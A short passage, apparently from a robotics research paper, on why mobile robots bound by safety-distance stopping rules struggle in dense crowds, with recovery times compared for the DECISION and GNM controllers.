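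In a crowd, a robot that stops safely may never get going again. Under the distance rules worked out earlier, even a robot moving at 0.25 m/s with fast sensors has to stop when someone comes within 0.31 metres. People in a queue or at a station exit stand closer than that. Backing away doesn't help much if others have filled the space behind the robot. DECISION took 2.2 seconds on average to recover from a moving obstacle, and GNM took 8.6, so a robot using either will spend most of its time recovering if someone crosses in front of it every two seconds.

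A planner that treats each person as a fixed obstacle may find no way through a crowd. People get through because others make room for them, and a learned policy could pick this up from demonstrations. In that case, the handoff would take control away from the only controller that might get the robot through. The robot must still follow the distance rule, so it would have to wait, ask people to let it pass, or take a route that avoids the crowd.
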